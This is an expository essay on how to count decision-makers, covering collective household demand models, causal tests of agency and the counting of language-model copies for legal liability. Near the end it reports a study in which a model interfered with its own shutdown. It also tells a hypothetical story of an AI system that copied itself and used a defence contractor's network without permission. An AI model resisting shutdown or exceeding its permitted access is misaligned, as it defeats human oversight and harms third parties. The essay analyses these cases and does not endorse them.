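Suppose a wife and husband have 100 to spend on food, wine and fuel, each priced at 1. Both spend half of their share of the money on food. The wife spends 40 per cent of hers on wine and 10 per cent on fuel, while the husband spends 10 per cent of his on wine and 40 per cent on fuel. If they always divide the money equally, their joint purchases are the same as those of one person who spends half her money on food and a quarter each on wine and fuel. Their Slutsky matrix is therefore symmetric, and we cannot tell from their purchases that there are two of them.

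Now suppose the division depends on prices. Each 1 per cent rise in the price of fuel relative to food lowers the wife's share by a tenth of a percentage point, perhaps because she would need to run a car if she left. The table gives the Slutsky matrix when husband and wife have equal shares, and shows separately any effect of the changing division.

| | Price of food rises | Price of wine rises | Price of fuel rises |
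|---|---|---|---|
| Food bought | −25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Wine bought | 12.5 + 3 = 15.5 | −18.75 | 6.25 − 3 = 3.25 |
| Fuel bought | 12.5 − 3 = 9.5 | 6.25 | −18.75 + 3 = −15.75 |

When the price of food rises, the wife gets a larger share, and she likes wine more than her husband does, so the couple's purchases of wine rise by 15.5 per unit of price instead of 12.5. A rise in the price of wine doesn't change their shares, so their purchases of food rise by only 12.5 per unit of price. For a single maximiser, these two numbers would be equal.

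All the adjustments come from changes in the wife's share. Each adjustment is how strongly purchases of a good respond to her share (0 for food, 30 for wine and −30 for fuel) multiplied by how strongly her share responds to a price (0.1 for the price of food, 0 for wine and −0.1 for fuel). The matrix of adjustments is therefore one column multiplied by one row, which means it has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such products that add up to it.

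Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori published the general result in 1998. They assumed that each member has a utility function and that the household, like the couples in Cherchye and colleagues' test, is efficient, so that it makes every affordable change that benefits one member without harming another. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *Characterizing Group Behavior*, give a short proof for a household of k members:

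1. An efficient household acts as if it were maximising μ₁U₁ + … + μₖUₖ, where Uₛ is the utility function of member s and the weight μₛ measures that member's power.
2. As long as the weights are fixed, this sum is a single utility function, so the Slutsky matrix is symmetric.
3. Prices may also change the weights. The weights add up to one, so at most k − 1 of them can vary independently, and each of these contributes a column multiplied by a row.
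4. The household's Slutsky matrix is therefore a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank at most k − 1.

Economists call this the collective model, as opposed to the older unitary model, which gives the whole household one utility function. The collective model allows members to care about each other and share goods, and it doesn't specify how they bargain. Chiappori and Ekeland summarise the result as saying that a household's consumption shows how many members it has.

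To apply it, an economist subtracts the transpose of the Slutsky matrix from the matrix itself, which cancels the symmetric part. For k decision-makers, the difference, M, has rank at most 2(k − 1), which is zero for one person, two for a couple and four for a group of three. In the example, M has rank two, but with only three goods its rank can never be higher, so any purchases would be consistent with a couple. Rejecting a couple takes at least five goods, and rejecting a group of three takes at least seven.

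Browning and Chiappori tested the collective model on Canadian household spending surveys. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and they did not reject the collective model for couples. The result for people living alone is a useful check because the number of people in those households was known beforehand. It would be more convincing if we were sure the test had enough power to detect an asymmetry there.

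### Three decision-makers in British families

Economists can also use distribution factors, which are variables that affect the members' bargaining power but not their preferences or their total budget. Examples include divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market. Distribution factors can affect purchases only by changing the weights, so the matrix of their effects also has rank at most k − 1. For a couple, any two factors must therefore affect all goods in the same proportions. If one factor raises purchases of wine by 3 and lowers purchases of fuel by 3, another factor that raises wine by 6 must lower fuel by 6.

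Anyck Dauphin and Bernard Fortin used this idea in 2001 to find the number of decision-makers. In the example above, if the couple buys 34 units of wine, we can calculate that the wife's share is 80 per cent and that the couple therefore buys 16 units of fuel. Once we know how much wine they buy, knowing who earns what doesn't help us predict how much fuel they buy. With three members, two shares can vary independently, so we would need to know the purchases of two goods. Dauphin and Fortin find the smallest number of goods whose purchases, once known, make the distribution factors useless for predicting purchases of the other goods, and then add one.

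Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2005), in *Household consumption choices in the presence of several decision makers*, applied this rule to British couples living with one child aged 16 or over. When they controlled for spending on food, the distribution factors still affected other purchases. When they also controlled for tobacco, the remaining factor had no significant effect on anything else, so they counted three decision-makers.

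*Are Children Decision-Makers Within the Household?* (Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues, 2010), the later version of the study, reports fuller tests. The sample contained 2,745 families, surveyed between 1982 and 1993, in which both parents and the child had earnings. The researchers divided each family's spending over two weeks into eleven categories and estimated how it varied with prices and with three distribution factors: the father's income, the mother's income relative to his, and the child's income relative to his. They tested for one decision-maker first and considered a larger number only after rejecting a smaller one. The table below gives the test statistics based on prices, with p-values in brackets. A low p-value is evidence against the number of decision-makers at the head of the column.

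| Sample | One | At most two | At most three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families | 445.5 (<0.001) | 62.6 (<0.001) | 4.0 (0.998) |
| Child is a daughter | 277.3 (<0.001) | 41.4 (0.049) | 1.9 (0.999) |
| Child is a son | 221.5 (<0.001) | 27.3 (0.504) | not tested |
| Child aged 16 to 21 | 298.2 (<0.001) | 49.1 (0.008) | 2.1 (0.999) |
| Child aged 22 or over | 186.4 (<0.001) | 23.3 (0.720) | not tested |

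The tests based on the distribution factors led to the same conclusion for all families together. The test statistics were 111.4 for one decision-maker, 48.8 for two and 1.4 for three, and only the hypothesis of three was compatible with the data. Dauphin and colleagues also tested the theory's requirement that prices and incomes work through the same weights, and did not reject it.

The model with three decision-makers fits almost too well. If it were exactly right, the price statistic for all families should average about 15, and a value as low as 4 should occur only about twice in a thousand samples. This suggests that the standard approximation behind the p-values is poor here, so the failure to reject three decision-makers is weaker evidence than it looks. The rejection of a single decision-maker is much more secure because the statistics are so large.

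Dauphin and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis of two decision-makers in families with grown-up sons, even though there were more of these families than families with daughters. This does not show that the sons had no influence on spending. Selection may also have affected the results, since children with more influence at home may be more likely to stay, while those with good prospects elsewhere may leave. The researchers expected this problem to be worst for the older children.

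### What the count takes for granted

The survey recorded each family only once, so nobody observed the same family at different prices. The researchers compared families interviewed in different months and assumed that, apart from differences such as region, season and owning a car or a house, they all responded to prices in the same way. From a sample of 8,235 people, they found three decision-makers in a typical family. This count depends on already knowing which purchases belonged to which family.

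The theory could not have identified who belonged to which family. Suppose two strangers each spend their own money on goods that affect nobody else. We cannot make one of them better off without taking money from the other, so together they satisfy the efficiency condition, and their combined purchases would look like those of an efficient couple. In Chiappori and Ekeland's theory, a group is any set of people whose total spending has this property, whether or not they live together.

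The test also cannot identify the decision-makers without outside information. Dauphin and colleagues point out that a minimum of three decision-makers in a three-person household implies that everyone is one, but a minimum of two would not show which two. Even the first inference requires knowing who lives in the household.

Another difficulty is that the distribution factors must not affect what people want. In the British data, families spent more on tobacco and less on recreational goods when children earned more relative to their fathers. This may be because the children had gained bargaining power. But earnings depend partly on hours of work, and people who work longer hours may want different things. Their earnings would then affect the family's spending even if nobody's bargaining power had changed.

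### Why the count is only a minimum

Even if these assumptions hold, a household may contain more decision-makers than the method counts. For example, the purchases of the couple who always divided their money equally fitted one utility function exactly. If a member's weight never changes, that member's utility function merges with the others into a single sum. Two members can also look like one if prices and incomes always change their weights together.

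Chiappori and Ekeland note that household members with identical preferences also count as one agent in this test, because moving power from one to the other would not change what the household buys.

Members of a household can have different tastes and still look like one person in purchase data if the household uses what it buys in a simple enough way. Suppose five people buy ingredients only to make one kind of soup to share. Each wants more soup, so they all agree to make as much as their budget allows, even if they disagree about how to divide the soup. Their purchases of ingredients will satisfy Slutsky symmetry, as one person's would. Chiappori and Ekeland show more generally that if a household turns its purchases into M products for its members to consume, and M is smaller than the number of members, its demand is consistent with that of a group of only M people.

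If the household isn't efficient, the count may be too high instead. Suppose a wife pays for the heating, and her husband decides how many jumpers to buy after seeing how warm the house is. Apart from ordinary substitution, prices then affect their joint purchases through both the division of money between them and the amount of heating he responds to. Each effect can contribute a column multiplied by a row, giving a matrix of rank two. An economist who assumed efficiency would infer at least three decision-makers when there were only two, who had failed to coordinate. Valérie Lechene and Ian Preston studied the Slutsky matrices of such non-cooperative couples in 2011. The apparent third decision-maker in the British families could therefore in principle reflect poor coordination between the parents, not the influence of the child.

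Whether households are efficient is therefore crucial, and the evidence that they are is weaker than it first appeared. Economists have tested the collective model many times and seldom rejected it, so some doubted that any data could count against it. In *Is consumption efficiency within households falsifiable?*, Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix (2017) argue that the standard tests are at fault. In the model, a couple has only one independent weight, so if two distribution factors both affect it, demand for each good should respond to both factors or to neither. In an informal review of published results, the three economists found that much of the evidence for the model seemed inconsistent with their stricter test.

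They then surveyed households in Burkina Faso. For monogamous households, the standard procedure did not reject efficiency but the new one clearly did, and the new one also rejected it for households with two wives. These rejections show that the model can be falsified, but in a household that isn't efficient, the rank no longer gives a minimum number of decision-makers. The results also show that passing the usual tests is not enough to establish efficiency, though they don't show that British families were inefficient.

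### Representative consumers and types

The same mathematics applies to a whole economy, treated as a very large group of consumers. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that individual rationality places almost no restrictions on total demand if there are enough consumers. Chiappori and Ekeland extend this result to efficient groups in general. A group with at least as many members as there are goods can produce nearly any pattern of demand, at least for small price changes. The number of goods therefore limits how many decision-makers can be detected. With eleven categories of spending, no one could use price effects to show that there are more than six decision-makers, even with data from an entire city.

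At the other extreme, the total purchases of a million people can look like those of one person. The economist Terence Gorman showed in 1953 that this happens if, at any given prices, everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way. Moving a pound from one person to another then doesn't change total purchases, so they depend only on prices and total income, as they would for a single "representative consumer". The people need not have identical preferences or buy the same things.

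A representative consumer is not an agent in addition to the people it represents, and its preferences may not reflect theirs. Alan Kirman pointed out in 1992 that a representative consumer can prefer situation A to situation B when every actual consumer prefers B to A.

Some economists deliberately count utility functions instead of people. In *How Many Types Are There?* (2013), Ian Crawford and Krishna Pendakur sorted purchases from a household survey into groups that each fit one utility function, as Seror later did, but they looked for the smallest possible number of groups. Four or five were enough for 500 observations.

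The survey covered more than five households, but Crawford and Pendakur were measuring how much preferences vary, so they could rightly put two households with compatible purchases into one type. Their method and the rank test both give the smallest number of utility functions that could explain the data. The British researchers could treat their number as a count of people because they studied the members of one kind of household at a time and assumed that each member had one utility function.

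That last assumption matters because a single person might need more than one. Suppose a woman's spending is a compromise between a planner and an impulsive "doer", as in Shefrin and Thaler's model, and cheap wine gives the doer more influence. If the compromise is efficient, her purchases have the same mathematical form as a couple's, and the test would give a minimum of two. Browning and Chiappori's results for people living alone suggest that such conflicts do not usually have a detectable effect on household budgets, though the theory does not imply this. Chiappori and Ekeland say only that a group behaves "as if" it had a certain number of independent decision-makers.

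### Preferences inside and outside a relationship

Economists seldom see who consumes what within a couple, so they often assume that people in couples have the same preferences as people living alone, whose purchases are easier to interpret. If this were true, economists could use utility functions estimated from single people to infer what each partner consumes.

In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) tests this assumption without tracking people as they enter or leave relationships. Hubner matches a couple with a single man and a single woman, then checks whether an efficient couple with those two people's preferences could have made the couple's purchases. The reasoning is the same as in Cherchye and colleagues' example with three receipts, except that the single people's purchases show which bundles each partner would prefer.

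With three goods and three years of data, Hubner distinguishes 64 possible types of single man, 64 types of single woman and 512 types of couple, according to which bundles they could have afforded when they chose others. Taking one type from each group gives 2,097,152 combinations, of which only 2,996 are compatible with stable preferences. Hubner tests whether some mixture of those 2,996 could produce the proportions of each type found among real couples and single people, and rejects this for household surveys from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain.

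Living with someone may change what a person wants, which would explain the rejection. If utility functions individuated agents, two people might then become two new agents by marrying. But the rejection could also come from sorting. People with certain preferences may be more likely to find or want a partner, so the two groups would differ even if nobody's preferences had changed. Sharing goods can also look like a change of preference, as when two people who share a car spend less on petrol and more on everything else. Hubner allows for this in some versions of the test.

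Hubner's hypothesis concerns the distribution of preferences in each group, so rejecting it does not show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same people before and after they moved in together.

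## Can cause and effect locate an agent before it is given a utility function?

An economist who counts the decision-makers in a household must first know which purchases the household made. Some computer scientists instead start by changing the consequences of a system's actions and seeing which parts of its behaviour adapt. They ask what those parts maximise only afterwards. If this works, it finds agents without starting from their bodies or their utility functions.

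### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that has set the most profitable price would change it on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay that size if the pipe were wider.

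Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right. It has a 0.75 probability of reaching the square it chose, and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The first row of this table describes that situation, and the others show what happens if an experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

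| Chance of reaching the chosen square | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

In the causal model, the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" for each of these three variables, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the one for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the one for the choice is the mouse's rule for choosing. An experimenter who changes a mechanism leaves the change in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it.

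The procedure for finding agents then has four steps:

1. Fix every mechanism except one, vary the fixed ones one at a time, and see whether the free one responds. The mouse's rule responds to the ice and the cheese, but neither of them responds to anything.
2. Cut the choice off from its effects, for example by putting the mouse on a random square whatever it chose. If its rule stops responding to the cheese, it was responding because of what the choice could achieve. The choice is therefore a decision.
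3. Make the cheese equally likely to appear in whichever square the mouse reaches. The mouse then ignores the ice, so its position was only a means to an end. It responds to changes in the cheese even though the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the cheese is its goal.
4. Assign decisions to the same agent if they are linked by a common goal, and to different agents if they are not.

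The first three steps improve on sorting receipts because the experimenter can find a decision and its goal without already knowing that there is a mouse. Kenton and colleagues prove that the whole procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

The fourth step needs another of the assumptions, which brings back the preference criterion. Kenton and colleagues consider a human and a robot that share a utility function, which only the human knows and the robot has to learn by watching. The procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent, which the researchers acknowledge is a mistake. It would also merge Ann, who packed for the weekend, with Ben, who booked it. The researchers suggest that a condition on what agents can recall might separate such pairs, but it might also split one person who forgets things into several agents.

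The fourth step can also divide a single person. If a woman chooses her lunch and her pension fund, and neither choice affects what she wants from the other, the procedure will count her as two agents. Kenton and colleagues adopt this rule because no experiment in their framework could show whether such independent decisions came from one agent or two. So their test finds decisions without using utility functions, but it counts agents by the goals behind those decisions.

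### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier tried to identify agents by observation alone. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent explanation specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available step towards it. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

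P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour according to the agent explanations, averaged over possible goals, and D is its probability according to the device explanations, averaged over possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The table gives the negative logarithms of D and A for several paths, so a lower number means a better explanation.

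| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then turning towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference makes the agent explanation more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. The result for the path that changes direction depends on allowing an agent to change its goal. If each agent must keep a single goal, the agent explanation scores 92.1 and the device explanation is more probable.

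An agent can therefore change goals without becoming a different agent. But Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" from the start. If Ann had steered the triangle towards the first balloon and Ben had then steered it towards the second, the path would have been the same, and the method's result would still have been one agent. We can use the method to test whether a given thing behaves like an agent, but not to work out how many agents are responsible for the behaviour.

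Kenton and colleagues object that if we rely on observation alone, we can also mistake accidental success for agency, as with the rock in the pipe. To rule this out, we have to know what the system would do if circumstances changed.

### Constant utility functions

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the idea of adapting to circumstances into a general definition. Call a setting of all the other mechanisms in a model a context, c, and let F(c) be the rule that a variable follows in that context. The variable is an agent with utility function U if, for every context c,

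F(c) is one of the rules s that maximise E[U | s, c]

where E is expected utility. This version uses "best response" as its standard of rationality, which means doing as well as possible given what everything else in the model is doing. Jørgensen and colleagues allow other standards too.

The mouse is an agent by this definition if U is 1 when it gets the cheese and 0 when it doesn't. But everything else is also an agent for some choice of U. If U is always 5, every rule has an expected utility of 5, so every rule is a best response and even the rock in the pipe counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing the rock this way makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantial ones.

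They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts. This excludes the rock, which does the same thing in every context, but still includes some things it should exclude. Suppose that a valve rusts when the water is acidic and then lets less water through. The valve's behaviour changes with the context, and whatever it does is a best response to a constant utility function, so it meets the definition of a non-trivial agent.

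Banning constant utility functions would not solve this problem, because we could still say that the valve maximises tomorrow's sunshine. Sunshine varies, but the valve can't affect it, so all the valve's rules would again be equally good. The second step of Kenton and colleagues' procedure works better. It tests whether the behaviour changes because of its effects. The valve would keep rusting even if the water it let through had no further effects, whereas the mouse stops adapting once its choices make no difference.

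### Two agents that act as one

Jørgensen and colleagues use their definition to ask when several agents form a single collective agent. They compare a detailed model with a simpler one that combines or omits some of its variables. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if every permitted change to the detailed model has the results that the simpler model predicts for the corresponding change. A group is a collective agent if a valid abstraction represents it as one agent. They also prove that, under certain conditions, components that never adapt cannot combine into a non-trivial agent.

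The paper's main example is an actor-critic, a type of learning program. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that prediction is to the actual reward.

Suppose such a program books holidays and receives a reward of 1 if the customer is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Customers are satisfied 90 per cent of the time when it is sunny and 20 per cent of the time when it rains.

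| Holiday | Chance of sun | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Mountains | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Sea, after the weather there gets worse | 0.3 | 0.41 |

The actor books the sea at first. When the weather there gets worse, the critic lowers its prediction to 0.41 and the actor switches to the mountains. If we held the predictions fixed, the actor would keep booking the sea whatever the weather. The critic responds to the weather, but its utility depends on accuracy, not customer satisfaction. So neither component maximises satisfaction, although together they book the holiday most likely to satisfy the customer.

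Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here, because the actor and the critic have different goals. They suggested that one could also describe the program as a single agent, but did not justify this. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model containing only the booking, the weather and the reward is a valid abstraction, and that in this model the booking is an agent whose utility is the reward. The program can therefore be correctly described as two agents or as one, depending on the level of description.

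The proof depends on more than the two utility functions. The critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the holiday that the actor books, so a badly wrong prediction for the other holiday would not lower that utility. If the critic predicted only 0.1 for the mountains, the actor would keep booking the sea even after the weather there got worse. Jørgensen and colleagues' model avoids this because its critic predicts the reward for both actions correctly. Two programs with the same pair of utility functions could therefore differ in whether they act as a single agent.

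The same is true of agents who share one utility function. Suppose Ann and Ben both assign 2 to going to the sea together, 1 to going to the mountains together and 0 to going to different places. If each expects the other to go to the mountains, each does best by going there too, and they end up with 1. A single agent choosing for both would have sent them to the sea. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game like this to show that two agents with a shared utility function need not form a collective agent if each just responds in the best way to the other's choice. If each instead assumes that the other will respond in the best way to its own choice, both go to the sea, and they do form a collective agent.

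This handles shared preferences better than merging everyone who has the same goal. Even when Ann and Ben act as one, the detailed model still represents them separately.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether countries behave like single agents under different voting systems. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point but were harmed by the world's total. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to convert these changes into changes in one utility function for each country. They then used the countries' utility functions to predict pollution after 500 new changes in preferences.

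The table compares the average error of these predictions with that of a baseline that ignores the changes in preferences.

| Voting system | Error with one agent per country | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves system, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the level of pollution that maximises their total utility. That total has the same mathematical form as the utility function the researchers assumed for a country, so treating the country as an agent is exactly right, and the small remaining error comes from estimation. The description wasn't guaranteed to work for median voting, but it did nearly as well there. It failed when a randomly chosen citizen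 decided for everyone, because the result depended heavily on which citizen was chosen.

Whether a group acts as one agent can thus depend on how its members make decisions, not just on what they want. But the experiment could not have discovered the countries, because the researchers specified which citizens belonged to which country and then asked how well a single utility function described each country.

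### What the modeller has to supply

The causal approach gives the modeller less freedom than Ross's index, because an experiment can show that something on the list of agents doesn't adapt to the effects of its actions. The result still depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer whose blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, and so whether its readings are correct.

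| Variables in the model | What the procedure labels a decision | What it labels the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They regard all three answers as reasonable for someone interested in only those variables. The second answer doesn't mean that a thermometer makes decisions. Somebody decided to build that kind of thermometer, and the model leaves out that earlier decision.

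The result also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one. Similarly, a computer program that has stopped learning usually isn't an agent by this definition, but the program together with its training process is.

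MacDermott, Fox and colleagues raise two further problems in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). First, Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure finds an agent in one version and none in the other. Second, the procedure assumes that some variables in the model represent utilities. If the mouse wants the cheese only to feed its young, and the model leaves out the young, the procedure will identify the cheese as the mouse's final goal.

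The causal test still isn't circular, because we can specify where the mouse is, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is without saying how many agents there are. But the number of agents we find depends on the variables we choose, the changes we permit and the level of detail. When different models give different numbers for mice or people, we can usually count bodies instead.

### Copies of a language model

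Programs that run on language models have no bodies to count. A conversation with one can move between chips in different places, and a program can copy itself and divide its work among the copies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that the model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents.

Arbel and colleagues are two legal scholars and a philosopher. They begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man asks an AI system based on Anthropic's Claude to speed up his internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems based on other companies' models. Months later, the FBI tells the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains, and whether the Claudes are one agent or eighteen.

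Arbel and colleagues want to know because they think the law will sometimes have to penalise AI agents themselves, not just the people who use them. A penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other carries on. They conclude that the law must then treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

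They therefore propose to count agents by looking for "coherent bundles of beliefs and desires". The system only has to behave as if it had these beliefs and desires, which need not be conscious. They also discuss counting by model, by instance (a single running copy) or by shared goals. Suppose the eighteen Claudes work with one instance of GPT-7, and all nineteen are trying to speed up the same connection.

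| Way of counting | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| By model | 2 |
| By instance | 19 |
| By goal, if each wants the connection to be faster | 1 |
| By goal, if each instance wants to be the one that makes it faster | 19 |

Engineers can apply the first two methods using their records. The last two follow the idea of a coherent bundle more closely, but they give different answers because the instances want different things. Arbel and colleagues call a goal "indexical" if an agent counts it as achieved only when that agent achieves it, as when Ann and Ben each wanted the apple for themselves.

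### Coherent bundles and the original circle

As with preferences, we cannot tell which beliefs and desires belong together from whether their contents cohere. Arbel and colleagues instead draw on an approach they trace to Locke, in which mental states belong to the same thinker if they interact in the way characteristic of mental states. For example, a belief that the router is slow and a desire for a faster connection belong together if they combine to cause a change in the router's settings.

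This definition avoids Davis's original circle because it doesn't specify whose belief or desire is involved. It also includes a causal connection between states, which preference orderings lack. But states in different agents interact too, as when Tony's story about his food poisoning puts a friend off pepperoni. We can still tell a connection inside one person's brain from one that runs through a conversation, but this difference may disappear with copies of a language model. An instance can leave notes for itself and later read them in exactly the same way it reads notes from another copy.

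The circularity returns when goals are indexical. Suppose two instances of Claude each have a goal they express as "I should help the user". To decide whether they have the same goal, we have to know what "I" refers to. If it refers to everything running on that model, they share one goal and form one agent. If it refers only to the instance, they have different goals and are two agents. Each reading of "I" is consistent with the number of agents it implies, just as both descriptions of the hotel guest who wanted a sea view were consistent.

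Arbel and colleagues recognise that whether an agent has achieved an indexical goal depends on which AI entities are part of it. But they also want to use goals to decide which entities belong to the agent. An observer who knew only how the instances worded their goals could not tell which of the two consistent answers was right.

A causal experiment could break the tie. We could offer an instance the chance to hand its task and its computing time to a copy that would do the job better. If it accepts whenever this helps the user and refuses when it doesn't, its goal apparently covers what its copies do. If it always insists on doing the job itself, its goal apparently doesn't. As in the approach of Kenton and colleagues, we change the effects of a choice and see whether the choice changes. But to run the experiment we have to track which instance is which, so we must already have counted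 the instances before we can learn how far their goals extend.

There is already a little evidence of this kind. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with attempts to shut them down, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of its first 100 trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models have a self-interested concern for their copies. A simpler possible explanation is that the warning drew more attention to the shutdown.

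Even if we knew that every instance had the same impersonal goal, we could not conclude that they were one agent in every sense. Two copies could share a goal but have different information, and so fail to coordinate, as Ann and Ben did. Similarly, the twins who are content if either succeeds have two bodies and make separate decisions, even though it makes sense to punish them together. Arbel and colleagues' criterion identifies the group that a penalty has to reach, which may contain several decision-makers.

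For practical purposes, they propose to avoid the problem with a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. People would own it and AI systems would run it, using a secure digital certificate to make contracts or spend its money. The law would attribute any action taken with the certificate to the A-corp, whichever AI instance used it. These systems would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since those with different goals could waste the A-corp's money and computing power. A-corps that shared control unwisely would tend to run out of both.

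An A-corp could give courts a stable defendant even if nobody knew how many agents were inside it. Counting A-corps would be easy because each would have an entry in a public register. But Arbel and colleagues expect some A-corps to employ systems with different goals and, in return, to let them use part of the A-corp's resources for their own purposes. One entry could therefore cover many coherent bundles of beliefs and desires.
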